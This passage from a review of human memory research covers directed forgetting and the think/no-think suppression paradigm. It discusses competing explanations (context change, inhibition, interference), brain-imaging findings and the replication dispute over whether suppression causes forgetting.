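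The context-change account has trouble explaining why a forget cue works only if people then study a second list. In classic experiments, people who learned words in one place recalled fewer of them in another, even though they had studied nothing in between. The forget cue may change context only weakly, with the second list strengthening the change. This explanation is reasonable, since imagination tasks also need a second list before they cause forgetting, but it was devised after the fact.

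### Long delays and dull tasks

The most direct test of the context-change explanation is to delay recall. Mental context drifts on its own as people move on to other things. After 20 minutes of puzzles, everyone's state of mind should be far from what it was during either list, so an extra change between the lists should no longer matter much. If the forget cue works by changing context, its effect should fade over the delay.

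Abel and Bäuml (2017) compared students told to remember list 1, students told to forget it, and students who imagined walking through their childhood home. The table shows the percentage of a chosen set of list 1 words that each group recalled.

| Experiment and delay | Told to remember | Told to forget | Imagined a childhood home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 30 seconds | 66.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| First, 20 minutes | 47.4 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
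| Second, 3 minutes | 60.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| Second, 24 hours | 43.1 | 31.9 | 42.4 |

At the short delays, imagining a childhood home lowered recall as much as trying to forget. At the long delays, imagining the home did not lower recall, but the forget cue still lowered it by 11 to 15 points. The two kinds of forgetting therefore seem to differ. Oddly, though, the students in the imagination groups recalled almost as much after 20 minutes or a day as other students did straight away, and Abel and Bäuml could not explain this.

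The 2017 procedure was unusual because students saw each list twice and received the first letter of each word as a cue. In 2019, Abel and Bäuml dropped both features, used two different imagination tasks, and found the same pattern.

The judged words were still harder to recall after 20 minutes, even though nobody should have been rehearsing them. This is evidence against the idea that context change produces the early forgetting and selective rehearsal sustains it. MacLeod and colleagues had suggested in 2003 that rehearsal might matter more over long delays, when people told to remember have time to go over both lists. If rehearsal during the delay were the cause, the gap in first-list recall between people told to forget and people told to remember should grow when they have less to do.

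Abel and Bäuml tested this by giving half of a new group of students a boring task during the 20 minutes. These students watched coloured shapes appear on a screen and pressed a key when the same shape appeared twice in a row, which rarely happened. The other half worked on a series of demanding puzzles. After the puzzles, students told to remember recalled 46.1% of list 1, and those told to forget recalled 23.6%. After the boring task, the figures were 36.9% and 34.8%, so the instruction to forget made practically no difference.

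This is the opposite of what selective rehearsal predicts, and the other accounts do not easily explain it either. If inhibition lasts, it is not obvious why watching shapes should lift it. If context is responsible, one long monotonous task should have changed people's mental state less than several different puzzles did, so the forgetting should have survived better. Abel and Bäuml admit that this last argument is an afterthought, because nobody has measured how much different tasks change mental context.

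Each group had only 32 students, so the result could be due to chance, but other studies have found similar effects. In a 2017 study by Schlichting and Bäuml, just over a minute of rest with music or pictures also removed the forgetting. In an earlier experiment, Abel and Bäuml found forgetting after 12 hours awake but not after 12 hours that included a night's sleep. Forgetting on instruction can therefore last for a day, but what people do in the meantime seems to matter as much as how long they wait.

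### What brings the first list back

People told to forget list 1 still recall less of it even when they learn before the test that it counts after all. In posthypnotic amnesia, by contrast, people recover much of what they forgot once the hypnotist cancels the suggestion.

Seeing some of the forgotten words again may be more effective. Bjork and Bjork gave 18 students a recognition test, in which they circled words from the second half of a list, before asking them to recall that half. In one version, four of the wrong answers were words the students had been told to forget, and in another all the wrong answers were new. After the version with only new words, the students still recalled the second half as well as if there had been no first half. After the version with four forgotten words, their recall fell to about the level of students who had been trying to remember everything. Bjork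 and Bjork concluded that seeing four words out of 16 had brought back the whole first half, which then interfered with recall of the second half as usual.

In a second experiment, students filled in the missing letters of words, including three of the 12 they had been told to forget. This did not restore the interference, even though the students completed most of those three. Coming across the words again seems to have mattered less than treating them as part of the earlier list.

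*Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition* reports results that conflict with both conclusions. Directed forgetting shrank only when people saw at least half of the list again, and it was intact when they saw a quarter of it. It shrank in indirect tests as well as direct ones. Only the words people saw again appeared to recover. Bjork and Bjork never asked anyone to recall the first half. They inferred that all of it had come back because people recalled the second half less well.

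A stricter test gives people some words from list 1 as cues and asks them to recall the rest. Goernert and Larson (1994), in *The Initiation and Release of Retrieval Inhibition*, used four or eight cue words and found directed forgetting only when people recalled without cues. Bäuml and Samenieh (2012), in *Influences of Part-List Cuing on Different Forms of Episodic Forgetting*, repeated the experiment with 72 students. They showed some students ten of the 15 words and asked everyone for the remaining five, giving the first letter of each.

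Without the ten cue words, students recalled 42.8% of the five targets from a list they had been told to remember and 21.1% from a list they had been told to forget. With the cues on the screen, they recalled 25.6% from the remembered list and 30.6% from the forgotten list. The cues helped with the forgotten list, but recall stayed below the 42.8% for the remembered list without cues. The original difference disappeared mainly because the cues made the remembered list harder to recall, an effect psychologists have known about since the 1960s. Reporting only the difference between the lists would exaggerate how much the cues helped students recall the forgotten list.

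Bäuml and Samenieh found the same kind of improvement when an imagination task had caused the forgetting, but not when interference from other lists had. They suggest that part of a list helps people remember the rest when they have lost access to the setting in which they learned it. Sahakyan and Kelley found that people also forgot less of list 1 if they mentally returned, just before the test, to the situation in which they had studied it. The context-change explanation predicts this, though the result is also consistent with a form of inhibition that blocks access to an episode.

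### Recognition and its exceptions

On recognition tests, people told to forget a list usually do as well as people told to remember it. Abel and colleagues still found no difference after 20 minutes and after 24 hours, and their analysis, which started from even odds, put the probability of no effect at about 90%. Inhibition theorists can explain this by saying that seeing a word again releases it from inhibition, and context theorists by saying that people can often recognize a word without remembering the occasion on which they saw it.

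The exceptions mostly involve tests that depend on remembering the occasion when a word was presented. *Context-dependent impairment of recollection in list-method directed forgetting* describes losses on recognition tests that require recollection, which means remembering the experience of seeing the word and not just finding it familiar. This fits the trouble that Geiselman and colleagues' students had in saying when they had heard a word. People may find the words as familiar as before but have more trouble remembering which list they came from.

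Lehman and Malmberg found a more puzzling exception in 2009, when they had people study an extra list before the usual two. The forget cue then reduced recognition of the middle list. Bäuml and colleagues see this as a challenge to the inhibition account and say nobody knows why an extra list makes such a difference. If ordinary recognition can suffer under some conditions, good recognition in the two-list version is weaker evidence about directed forgetting in general.

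### What happens to the stored words

The word-completion task in Bjork and Bjork's second experiment indirectly measured what remained in memory. Students completed about a quarter of the fragments when they had not recently seen the word, 81% when the word came from a first half they were trying to remember, and 74% when it came from a first half they had been told to forget. The difference between 81% and 74% was not significant. Even if the difference were real, the words they had been told to forget kept most of their influence on the task.

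Kimball and Bjork (2002) had people study lists of the 15 words most strongly associated with another word, which was left off the list. Compared with people told to remember the first list, people told to forget it recalled fewer of its words but falsely recalled the missing word more often. They must have retained enough of the list to bring its theme to mind.

Savings in relearning could provide a further test. Bjork and Bjork cite experiments in which people relearned forgotten items as easily as remembered ones. But Geiselman and colleagues had pointed out that, in one of these experiments, a second look may have helped more with poorly learned items, so equal performance after relearning does not prove that the forgotten and remembered items were equally strong beforehand.

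In both the retrieval inhibition and context change accounts, the words stay in storage but people fail to retrieve them. In the terms of the previous section, the words remain available but become less accessible. Selective rehearsal also erases nothing, but it implies a difference in storage, because people told to remember list 1 strengthen their memory of it with extra practice, while people told to forget it have only their original study. The judged words and the usual recognition results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of the three accounts explains why a boring task should remove the effect, so the evidence that most of the forgotten words survive is better than the evidence about why people fail to recall them.

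## Stopping retrieval: the think/no-think experiments

In the list method, experimenters ask people to forget everything they studied before a certain point. Outside the laboratory, people more often want to keep one memory out of mind when they see a reminder of it. Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, studied this by adapting a task in which people get used to responding to a signal and must sometimes hold the response back. In their version, the think/no-think task, people hold back a memory instead.

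People first see 50 word pairs, such as WAFFLE and MAPLE, for five seconds each. (This pair is an illustration; Anderson and Green's own pairs included "ordeal" and "roach".) WAFFLE then appears alone, and they try to say "maple". If they give no answer, the right one appears on the screen. This continues until they can recall at least half of the pairs.

In the next phase, only the first word of a pair appears. If WAFFLE is a think item, people say "maple" as fast as they can. If it is a no-think item, they must look at WAFFLE for four seconds without letting MAPLE come to mind, and they hear a loud beep if they say it. They study the no-think cues beforehand so they know which ones to suppress. Two thirds of the trials call for an answer, so answering becomes a habit they have to override on no-think trials. Pairs appear once, eight times or 16 times in this phase, except for baseline pairs,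 which do not appear.

In the final test, called the same-probe test, the experimenters say that the earlier instruction no longer applies, then show every cue again and ask for its partner. They compare no-think items with baseline items because people could recall think items better than no-think items merely from having practiced them. If people recall no-think items less well than baseline items, the difference is forgetting beyond the ordinary kind, and is called suppression-induced forgetting.

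Anderson and Green found that 32 students remembered a think item better the more often they had recalled it, and a no-think item worse the more often they had suppressed it. After 16 suppressions, which took about a minute in all, recall was reliably below baseline. Reminders normally help memory, but students who had seen WAFFLE 16 times while suppressing its partner were less able to recall the partner than if they had not seen WAFFLE since learning the pair.

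The loss is usually modest, and some laboratories have failed to find it. In one experiment in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (2018), people recalled 80% of baseline items and 73% of suppressed ones.

Anderson and Green's students might have remembered the suppressed words but withheld them. In a second experiment, the researchers encouraged guessing and paid 25 cents for each correct answer. In a third, they told students that trying not to think of a word usually improves memory for it, and most students believed them. The forgetting was much the same in both. A fourth group silently recalled MAPLE when they saw WAFFLE and showed no forgetting, so not saying a word is apparently not enough to cause forgetting. That group had only 16 students, but the difference from the other three experiments was statistically significant.

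### Testing with a new cue

Poor recall from WAFFLE has several possible explanations. One is associative interference. The person may have avoided MAPLE by thinking of breakfast or a favourite café, and these thoughts now compete with MAPLE whenever WAFFLE appears. Another is that repeated stopping may have weakened the link from WAFFLE to MAPLE. A third is retrieval inhibition, in which repeated stopping may have made MAPLE itself harder to recall.

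An independent-probe test is meant to separate these explanations. The experimenter shows TREE and the letter M, and asks for a studied word that fits. TREE did not appear on any no-think trial, so neither the thoughts people attached to WAFFLE nor a weak link from WAFFLE should affect recall. If people still have trouble recalling MAPLE, the problem seems to be in the memory of MAPLE itself. Anderson and Green gave "insect" and the letter "r" for "roach", and found about as much forgetting as with the original cue. In the 2018 experiment, recall from new cues was 55% for baseline items and 50% for suppressed ones. *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, with roughly 500 people, also found forgetting with both the original and new cues, and no reliable difference between them.

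The argument depends on TREE being an independent cue. Someone learning WAFFLE and MAPLE may have thought of trees, or may get from TREE to MAPLE at the test by thinking back to WAFFLE. Wang et al. (2015) avoided relying on what words already meant to people by teaching them two cues for the same word, as if they had learned both WAFFLE and LADDER as cues for MAPLE. For some words, people then learned a new partner for the first cue. For others, they suppressed the word when they saw the first cue. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* reports that learning a new partner reduced recall only from that cue, while suppression reduced recall from both.

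### Interference at a later step

The argument also depends on recall being a single step from cue to word. *An interference account of cue-independent forgetting in the no-think paradigm* (Tomlinson, Huber and colleagues, 2009) uses an older model in which a person first locates a memory trace, then completes it. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue has located the trace but not completed it.

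Suppose a person has learned to pair "plane" with "doctor". On a no-think trial, "plane" may lead them to an incomplete trace, something like "d_ct_r", before they can stop retrieval. They then sit quietly for four seconds, which becomes another response to that trace. When "nurse" later leads to the same trace, the competing response makes it harder to complete. The person then forgets "doctor" whichever cue is given, although nothing has suppressed the memory.

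In the model,

probability of recall = probability of locating the trace × probability of completing it

and

probability of completing it = *T* / (*T* + *O* + 1)

*T* is the strength of the correct response, *O* is the strength of the response learned on no-think trials, and the 1 stands for everything learned before the experiment. For weakly learned pairs, the best-fitting values were *T* = 5.9 and *O* = 1.0. A baseline item has no competing response, so the chance of completing it is 5.9 / 6.9, or 0.86, compared with 5.9 / 7.9, or 0.75, for a no-think item. A new cue such as "nurse" locates either kind of item with probability 0.55, so predicted recall is 47% for baseline items and 41% for no-think items.

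If this is right, any other response should cause as much forgetting as sitting quietly. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore told 84 students to press the enter key quickly when they saw certain cues, without mentioning suppression of the words paired with those cues. The students had learned each pair until they recalled it correctly either once (weak) or three times (strong). The table shows the percentage correct on each test. In the recognition test, students chose between the studied word and another word related to the new cue.

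| Test | Learning | Baseline | No-think | Press enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | Weak | 73 | 60 | 62 |
| Original cue | Strong | 86 | 83 | 82 |
| New cue | Weak | 54 | 44 | 49 |
| New cue | Strong | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Recognition | Weak | 94 | 92 | 93 |
| Recognition | Strong | 94 | 95 | 96 |

Pressing a key caused about as much forgetting as trying not to think of the memory. The model came close to the observed averages but failed a strict statistical test of fit. Tomlinson and colleagues showed that forgetting on a test with a new cue does not by itself prove inhibition, though they did not claim to have disproved it.

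van Schie, Fawcett and Anderson (2023), in *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting*, suspected an unusual feature of that experiment. Nobody had told the students which cues went with which task, so they had to find out by trial and error. After 19 rounds they were still right only 84% of the time. A student who saw a press-enter cue might have started to recall its partner, remembered getting this wrong before, and stopped. That is very close to a no-think trial.

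Van Schie and colleagues split 80 Dutch-speaking students into two groups, one that suppressed retrieval and one that pressed the spacebar. As in Tomlinson and colleagues' study, the students learned by trial and error what to do for each cue, and both groups showed forgetting. They then ran the experiment with another 80 students but coloured the cues green or red to show what to do, as most think/no-think experiments do. This time only the group that suppressed retrieval showed forgetting. The order of the tests also mattered. Tomlinson and colleagues had always tested the new cues last. When van Schie and colleagues tested them first, pressing the spacebar caused no reliable forgetting across the two experiments combined.

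This weakens the case for interference, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The Bayes factors in favour of no forgetting from the spacebar were between 3 and 4, and the differences between the groups were only just significant. The interference model also requires people to locate the unwanted memory on some trials before they do something else. Someone who stares at WAFFLE for three seconds will probably locate it, but someone who sees red and has to hit the spacebar within a second and a half may not have time. The experiment shows that pressing a key is not enough to cause forgetting, but no-think trials could still attach a competing response to the memory.

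The experiment with two cues is harder to explain with the interference model, because learning a new partner for one cue should also have given the memory a competitor. The model can explain the result only if people rarely thought of the old word while learning the new one. Some supporters of inhibition also believe that people can suppress a memory only after it begins to come to mind. Under both accounts, then, people should forget more of the memories that intrude than of those that never start to come to mind.

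### Direct suppression and thought substitution

The instruction "Don't think of it" doesn't tell people which method to use. With direct suppression, they stop the memory from coming to mind, or push it out if it does, without replacing it. With thought substitution, they deliberately think of something else. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* reports that both cause similar amounts of forgetting. But substitution gives the cue a new associate, which can interfere with the original memory. In a 2009 experiment by Bergström and colleagues, substitution caused forgetting only when people were tested with the original cue, while direct suppression also caused forgetting when they were tested with a new one. An experiment that does not specify the method may therefore mix two kinds of forgetting.

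Researchers in Hungary compared the methods by reversing the pair. One group of 30 people suppressed MAPLE eight times when they saw WAFFLE, and later had trouble recalling it from that cue. Another 30 went through the same trials, but at the test they saw MAPLE and had to recall WAFFLE. If people had inhibited MAPLE itself, it should have been a poor cue. Instead, they recalled more from suppressed words than from baseline words. A repeat with different word pairs gave the same result.

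The no-think trials had shown people WAFFLE eight times, which might explain why they recalled it so easily. But other people, who saw WAFFLE just as often and said a substitute word aloud each time, recalled it no better than baseline. The researchers concluded that people inhibit the path from WAFFLE to MAPLE and leave MAPLE and the path back to WAFFLE intact. A supporter of item inhibition could reply that showing MAPLE releases it from inhibition, but this would bring recall back to baseline, not above it. In unpublished studies, the same laboratory had also failed to find forgetting with independent probes. If the Hungarian account is right, people suppress something narrower than "the memory itself".

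### Brain activity during suppression

Anderson et al. (2004), in *Neural Systems Underlying the Suppression of Unwanted Memories*, scanned 24 people during the task. Several regions of the prefrontal cortex were more active during no-think trials than during think trials, and the hippocampus was less active. People with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper side of the frontal lobes, forgot more, whether the test used the original cues or new ones.

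Bäuml and Hanslmayr argued that lower hippocampal activity on no-think trials counts against interference, because learning competing responses on those trials should raise memory-related activity. Huber, Tomlinson and colleagues (2010), in *Reply to Bäuml and Hanslmayr*, answered that their model needs very little such learning. In the model's best fit, people learn 31 times as much on think trials as on no-think trials, so Huber and colleagues would expect less hippocampal activity on no-think trials. The comparison with think trials also leaves open whether suppression lowers activity or recall raises it. Another study did find activity below a resting baseline, but Huber and colleagues pointed out that people may be remembering many things while at rest.

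Either explanation fits the finding that no-think words people later forgot had produced more hippocampal activity than those they later remembered. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the forgotten words had intruded, and that people had then worked harder to suppress them. Huber and colleagues interpreted the extra activity as the new learning that their model requires.

Later work has strengthened the case that stopping a memory draws on general control. In *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought*, Apšvalka, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) had 24 people alternate in the scanner between stopping a button press and stopping a memory. They trained a computer program to detect from activity in two right prefrontal regions whether someone was stopping a movement, and it could also detect when people were suppressing a thought. Their statistical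 models indicated that these regions reduced activity in the motor cortex when people stopped a movement and in the hippocampus when they stopped a memory. This is good evidence of active control, but it does not show what state the stored memory is in afterwards.

Direct suppression and thought substitution also differ in brain activity. During substitution, the left prefrontal cortex is more active, and hippocampal activity stays level or rises.

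If suppression quiets the hippocampus, it may disrupt memory for other events around that time. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* describes this effect, which Hulbert and colleagues (2016) reported and called an amnesic shadow. People forgot unrelated events that came shortly before or after periods of suppression. Nobody had tried to suppress those events, so competing responses to their cues probably don't explain the forgetting. But people may never have formed proper memories of those events. The shadow is therefore evidence that suppression interferes with the hippocampus, but weaker evidence about what happens to a word like MAPLE that people had already learned well.

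### Blocked access or a weaker trace

A recognition test should help show whether suppression damages the memory trace, because the person doesn't have to recall the word. Tomlinson and colleagues found no loss on their recognition test and concluded that the memories were intact. But scores were close to perfect, so a small loss would have been hard to detect. The students had also just tried to recall the words from the original cues, which may have affected their scores.

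Waldhauser, Lindgren and Johansson (2012), in *Intentional Suppression Can Lead to a Reduction of Memory Strength*, left out the recall tests. Twenty-two Swedish speakers suppressed each no-think item 18 times, then judged whether words were old or new. Their recognition score, the proportion of old words correctly accepted minus the proportion of new words wrongly accepted, was 0.798 for baseline words and 0.745 for suppressed words. Their correct responses to suppressed words were also slower. Waldhauser and colleagues concluded that suppression had weakened the individual memory traces.

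Think items should have benefited from 18 rounds of practice, but they scored 0.787, slightly below baseline. When the researchers counted only words that people had recalled correctly at the end of learning, the difference between think and no-think items was no longer significant. Seeing a cue repeatedly may have made its partner harder to recognize alone, whether people retrieved the partner or suppressed it. The loss from suppression held up when the researchers adjusted statistically for this. No-think items still scored 0.745, far above the zero expected from people who had never studied the words, so if suppression weakens traces, it weakens them only slightly.

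Several experiments using indirect tests suggest that suppressing a memory weakens its unconscious influence on thought. This is surprising because many psychologists, following Freud, have assumed that the influence persists. Studying a picture normally makes it easier to identify later, but Kim and Yi found that suppression reduced this benefit.

*The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* (Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy, 2018) looked at the meaning of words instead. Forty students learned pairs of Hebrew words and suppressed some of them ten times, having been told not to think of substitutes. They then answered questions such as whether a fig is a kind of vehicle. People usually answer faster about words they have recently studied, but this advantage disappeared for suppressed words. The questions had shown the students every word again, yet they still recalled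 fewer of the suppressed ones afterwards. In the list method, by contrast, seeing some of the forgotten words again can remove the forgetting.

The students could have noticed that the words came from the earlier task. Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, made this less likely by presenting the second task as a separate study of creativity. People saw three words, such as "measure", "worm" and "video", and looked for a fourth that went with all of them. The answer, "tape", was a word some of them had learned with "nylon" and then suppressed. Most of the other puzzles had answers that had not appeared before. People are normally more likely to come up with an answer if they have studied it, but suppressed words had no such advantage, even for people who noticed no connection between the tasks. The puzzle words were unrelated to "nylon", so thoughts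 attached to that word are unlikely to explain the result.

A second experiment gave the same result, except that the effect of suppression disappeared when the researchers told people to use their memory of the earlier words to solve the puzzles. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that people in the ordinary condition had not been secretly trying to remember the words. It also suggests that people could still retrieve the suppressed words if they tried, though this is hard to reconcile with the independent-probe test, where people do search their memory and still have trouble recalling them.

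However, Taubenfeld and colleagues mention work by Angello, Storm and Smith in which suppression affected direct tests of the visual form of words but not indirect versions of the same tests. Losing an indirect benefit is also much less serious than losing a memory. People knew the word "tape" long before the experiment, and suppression removed the small boost from having studied it recently. Someone can lose that boost and still recall the pair when asked. Taken together, the results are difficult to explain if suppression only blocks the route from one cue, but they do not show that it erases anything.

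### Fading after a delay

If the forgetting lasted, it would be easier to explain as damage to the memory trace. Davidson, Hellerstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Suppression-induced forgetting diminishes following a delay of either sleep or wake*, had 50 people learn words paired with neutral or unpleasant images and suppress some of the images. People tested immediately showed forgetting, but those tested three and a half hours later did not, whether they had slept or stayed awake. With so few people in each condition, a small remaining effect would have been easy to miss.

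Noreen and MacLeod (2014) used people's memories of their own lives and waited much longer. They found forgetting straight after suppression, but none at follow-ups a few months and a year later. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* reports that the benefit of practising recall of other memories had also gone. A single laboratory session may neither improve nor impair memory a year later.

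A difference between suppressed and baseline items can disappear over a delay in two ways. The suppressed memories may come back, or people may go on forgetting the baseline memories until they remember both equally badly. Only recovery would show that the suppressed memories had been available all along. Testing the same people before and after the delay, as Tulving did with repeated recall, could show which happened.

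## Does suppression cause forgetting? The replication dispute

Some researchers have looked for suppression-induced forgetting immediately after the no-think trials, when it should be strongest, and found little or none. Others have found it in hundreds of people. Inhibition and interference are both explanations of this effect, so they depend on whether and under what conditions it occurs, and how large it is.

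### Early failures and a reanalysis

Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues tried three times to reproduce Anderson and Green's results and found no reliable forgetting with either the original cues or new ones (*Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, 2006).

Ineke Wessel had tried the task even earlier, in 2001 and 2002, using a Dutch translation of Anderson and Green's instructions. She found no significant forgetting and did not publish the data. *A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression* (Wessel, Albers and colleagues, 2020) reported them, along with an unpublished experiment from 2007 and new analyses of two published ones.

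A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of a statistical test instead of choosing one. There were many reasonable versions here because most people remember most of the words, so a few low scorers can sway the average. Researchers can keep those low scores, delete them, move them closer to the rest, or use a test that depends less on them. They can also adjust for which word list people learned and which memory test came first. Wessel and colleagues combined these options into 27 analyses for each memory test in each sample. The table shows how far recall of suppressed words fell below recall of baseline words before unusual scores were adjusted or removed, and how many of the 27 analyses were significant.

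| Sample | Students | Loss with original cue (points) | Significant analyses | Loss with new cue (points) | Significant analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001–2002) | 49 | 4.9 | 1 of 27 | 0.0 | 0 of 27 |
| 2 (2007) | 36 | 4.3 | 25 of 27 | 2.6 | 1 of 27 |
| 3 (2002–2003) | 68 | 4.7 | 10 of 27 | 2.9 | 0 of 27 |
| 4 (2004–2005) | 80 | 8.8 | 26 of 27 | −0.8 | 0 of 27 |

With the original cue, students in every sample recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words, although the number of significant analyses ranged from 1 to 26 across samples. The average loss over all 233 students was about 6 points, and the losses in the first three samples were nearly identical. Sample 2 produced far more significant results than sample 1 because its scores varied about half as much. Its students had learned every pair before they began suppressing, and they had 12 words in each condition instead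 of five.

Wessel's 2005 paper on the students in Sample 3 reported one of the significant results as evidence of suppression. Wessel and colleagues now say that this conclusion was too firm, because deleting or adjusting the unusual scores would often have led to a different one.

The results with new cues were weaker. Only one of 108 analyses was significant, and the average loss was about 1 point. Wessel and colleagues consider this a problem for inhibition theory, which predicts forgetting with any cue. The analyses could still have missed a small loss, because most of these students had only five words in each condition.

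### A null result online

Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Suppression-induced forgetting* (2023). It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected the data. The team also took advice from Wessel and Jonathan Fawcett, another psychologist who had published on the effect.

The researchers recruited English speakers through a website and tested them by video call, with an experimenter present throughout. Of the 213 people who started, 39 could not learn all 54 word pairs within 25 minutes, and the researchers excluded another 15 who admitted checking their memory for the suppressed words too often. The final sample was 150 people, half from Western countries and half from elsewhere. Each person suppressed 12 words 12 times each, with instructions to block the word out and not to think of a substitute.

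With the original cues, people recalled 78.6% of suppressed words and 79.1% of baseline words (*d* = 0.03). With new cues, they recalled 72.8% and 73.9% (*d* = 0.06). Practice improved memory, since people recalled 97.8% of the think words from their original cues, so they had evidently paid attention to at least the think trials.

The Bayes factors favoured no effect by nearly eight to one with the original cues and nearly six to one with new ones. Both compare no effect with a range of possible effects, some much larger than anyone would expect from this task, so comparing no effect with particular sizes is more informative. By a rough calculation, the results with the original cues were about 200 times as probable under no effect as under a *d* of 0.3, about eight times as probable as under a *d* of 0.2, and only 1.4 times as probable as under a *d* of 0.1. The experiment is therefore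 strong evidence against a moderate effect in this setting, but it could not distinguish a very small effect from none.

The choice of words also affected the results. The researchers rotated three word lists so that each list served as baseline, think and no-think words for different people. In one of the three arrangements, people recalled 71% of suppressed words from new cues and 81% of baseline words, which alone would look like clear evidence of forgetting. In another, they recalled more suppressed words than baseline words. The arrangements differed mainly in how well people recalled the baseline words, so some lists were probably easier. In a small experiment that did not balance the lists well, differences in difficulty could easily look like forgetting or hide it.

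*Two replications of Wiechert et al.'s (2023) online Think/No-Think study* (Wessel, Lehmann and Wiechert, 2024) followed this up with undergraduates. According to two student theses from the University of Groningen, *To Suppress, To Remember or To Forget Intrusive Memories* and one by Herholz, a laboratory replication did find significant forgetting. Online testing might have been the problem, but a significant result in one setting and a non-significant result in another do not show that the settings differ, because the two results may be close together on either side of the significance threshold. To test for a difference, researchers would need to randomly assign people to online or laboratory testing and compare the amounts of forgetting.

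### A small difference in Bochum

In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) tested 80 people in person at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They suspected that scoring each word as remembered or forgotten was too crude, because someone might still recall a suppressed word but take longer to do so. So they also timed the answers.

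Each person had ten words in each condition and suppressed each no-think word ten times. Half the people tried to clear their minds and the other half thought of a substitute. On the final test, recall was 3 percentage points lower for the suppressed words than for the baseline words. The difference was barely significant (*p* = .040), but the Bayes factor in favour of an effect was 0.89, so the data were slightly more probable if there was no effect.

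These two results are less contradictory than they look. A *p* value just under .05 is weak evidence, and the significance test compared ranks, while the Bayes factor compared averages. The 95% interval around the average difference ran from a 1-point gain to a 7-point loss, so the experiment is compatible with both no forgetting and the amount that supporters of the effect expect. When the researchers left out nine people with mental or neurological conditions, the difference was no longer significant, although it was about the same size.

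People were not reliably slower to recall suppressed words than baseline words, though they were faster to recall the words they had practised. Wolsink and colleagues tested too few people to detect small effects on recall accuracy or speed. Recall was also close to its maximum, at 89% for baseline words.

### The evidence for an effect

*Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample* reports the largest single experiment on the other side, from Southwest University in China. Liu and colleagues analysed the recall of 492 of their 497 students, 141 of whom did the no-think trials in a brain scanner. When tested with the original cues, students recalled 78% of baseline words and 70% of suppressed ones. With new cues, they recalled 48% and 42%. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

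The result with new cues is hard to interpret because students recalled only 43% of the think words from new cues, although they had repeatedly practised recalling those words. If practising a word and suppressing it both reduce recall from a new cue by about the same amount, the loss may come from something the two conditions share, such as seeing the original cue many times. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice tied the think words more closely to their original cues, which made other cues less useful. Suppression may work differently and happen to cause a similar loss. But if the unwanted word sometimes came to mind on no-think trials, those trials could also have tied it more closely to its original cue.

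In the meta-analysis *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2021) pooled 25 studies and found an average forgetting effect of 0.28 in healthy people, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.43. They warned that publication bias may have inflated this figure. Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, combined 500 effects from 120 studies. On average, recall was about 6 points lower for suppressed words than for baseline words when people were given the original cues, and 5 to 6 points lower when they were given new ones. On recognition tests, the difference was 2 to 4 points. The typical *d* range of 0.20 to 0.40 comes from this analysis.

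Six points is less than one word in most experiments. With 12 words per condition, it is 0.72 of a word, so ten people together would forget about seven more suppressed words than baseline words. Wessel's first sample, which followed the original design, had five words per condition, so forgetting one word changed a student's score by 20 points. A 6-point average loss there amounts to one extra forgotten word for every three or four students. People's scores differ by more than this for many other reasons, so researchers need large samples to measure the effect.

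Clark and colleagues also report substantial heterogeneity, meaning that the studies differ by more than chance would explain. So even if the average effect is well above zero, a new experiment with different materials or instructions could have a true effect close to zero. The 500 effects are not independent, since there were about four per study and many came from the same people.

### Possible reasons for the null results

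Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two largest experiments. Liu and colleagues found a loss of 8 points with the original cues, while Wiechert and colleagues found a loss of about half a point. Yet both teams told people to block the word out without using a substitute and showed each no-think cue 12 times. Recall of baseline words from the original cues was also almost identical, at 78% and 79%. One obvious difference is that Liu and colleagues tested students in person, while Wiechert and colleagues tested a more varied group by video.

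Online testing could matter because suppression is tedious, and people may feel more obliged to make the effort in a laboratory. In either setting, someone suppressing a memory looks the same as someone waiting for the next trial. The excellent recall of think words shows that Wiechert's participants followed instructions when they had to answer aloud, but it doesn't show whether they tried to suppress memories on no-think trials, when they had to stay silent.

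Compliance is a related explanation. After the final tests, Liu and colleagues asked students how often they had checked whether they still remembered the suppressed words, and scored the answers from 0 to 12. Students who reported more checking tended to show less forgetting. Neither the 24 students who scored 4 nor the 15 who scored higher showed any sign of forgetting. The correlation was modest, at about −0.21, so checking accounted for only about 4% of the differences in forgetting between students. The causation may also run partly the other way, because students who had just recalled the suppressed words easily might conclude that they had been checking.

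Poor compliance does not explain the online result well. Wiechert and colleagues used a similar questionnaire and excluded anyone who scored above 4. Of the remaining participants, the 63 who reported no checking still showed almost no forgetting (*d* = 0.05 with the original cues and 0.08 with new ones). Among the 173 Chinese students with a perfect score, the loss with the original cues was about 10 points. Unless the online participants were less honest about their effort, something other than compliance caused the difference between the two groups.

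Differences in strategy might also explain the conflicting results, since early experiments did not specify one. Stramaccia and colleagues found larger effects when the instructions named a particular method. In Clark and colleagues' analysis, substitution caused more forgetting than direct suppression with the original cues and less with new ones. Wiechert and colleagues asked participants to use direct suppression, which might have reduced the effect with the original cues but should have increased it with new cues, and they found almost no effect with either.

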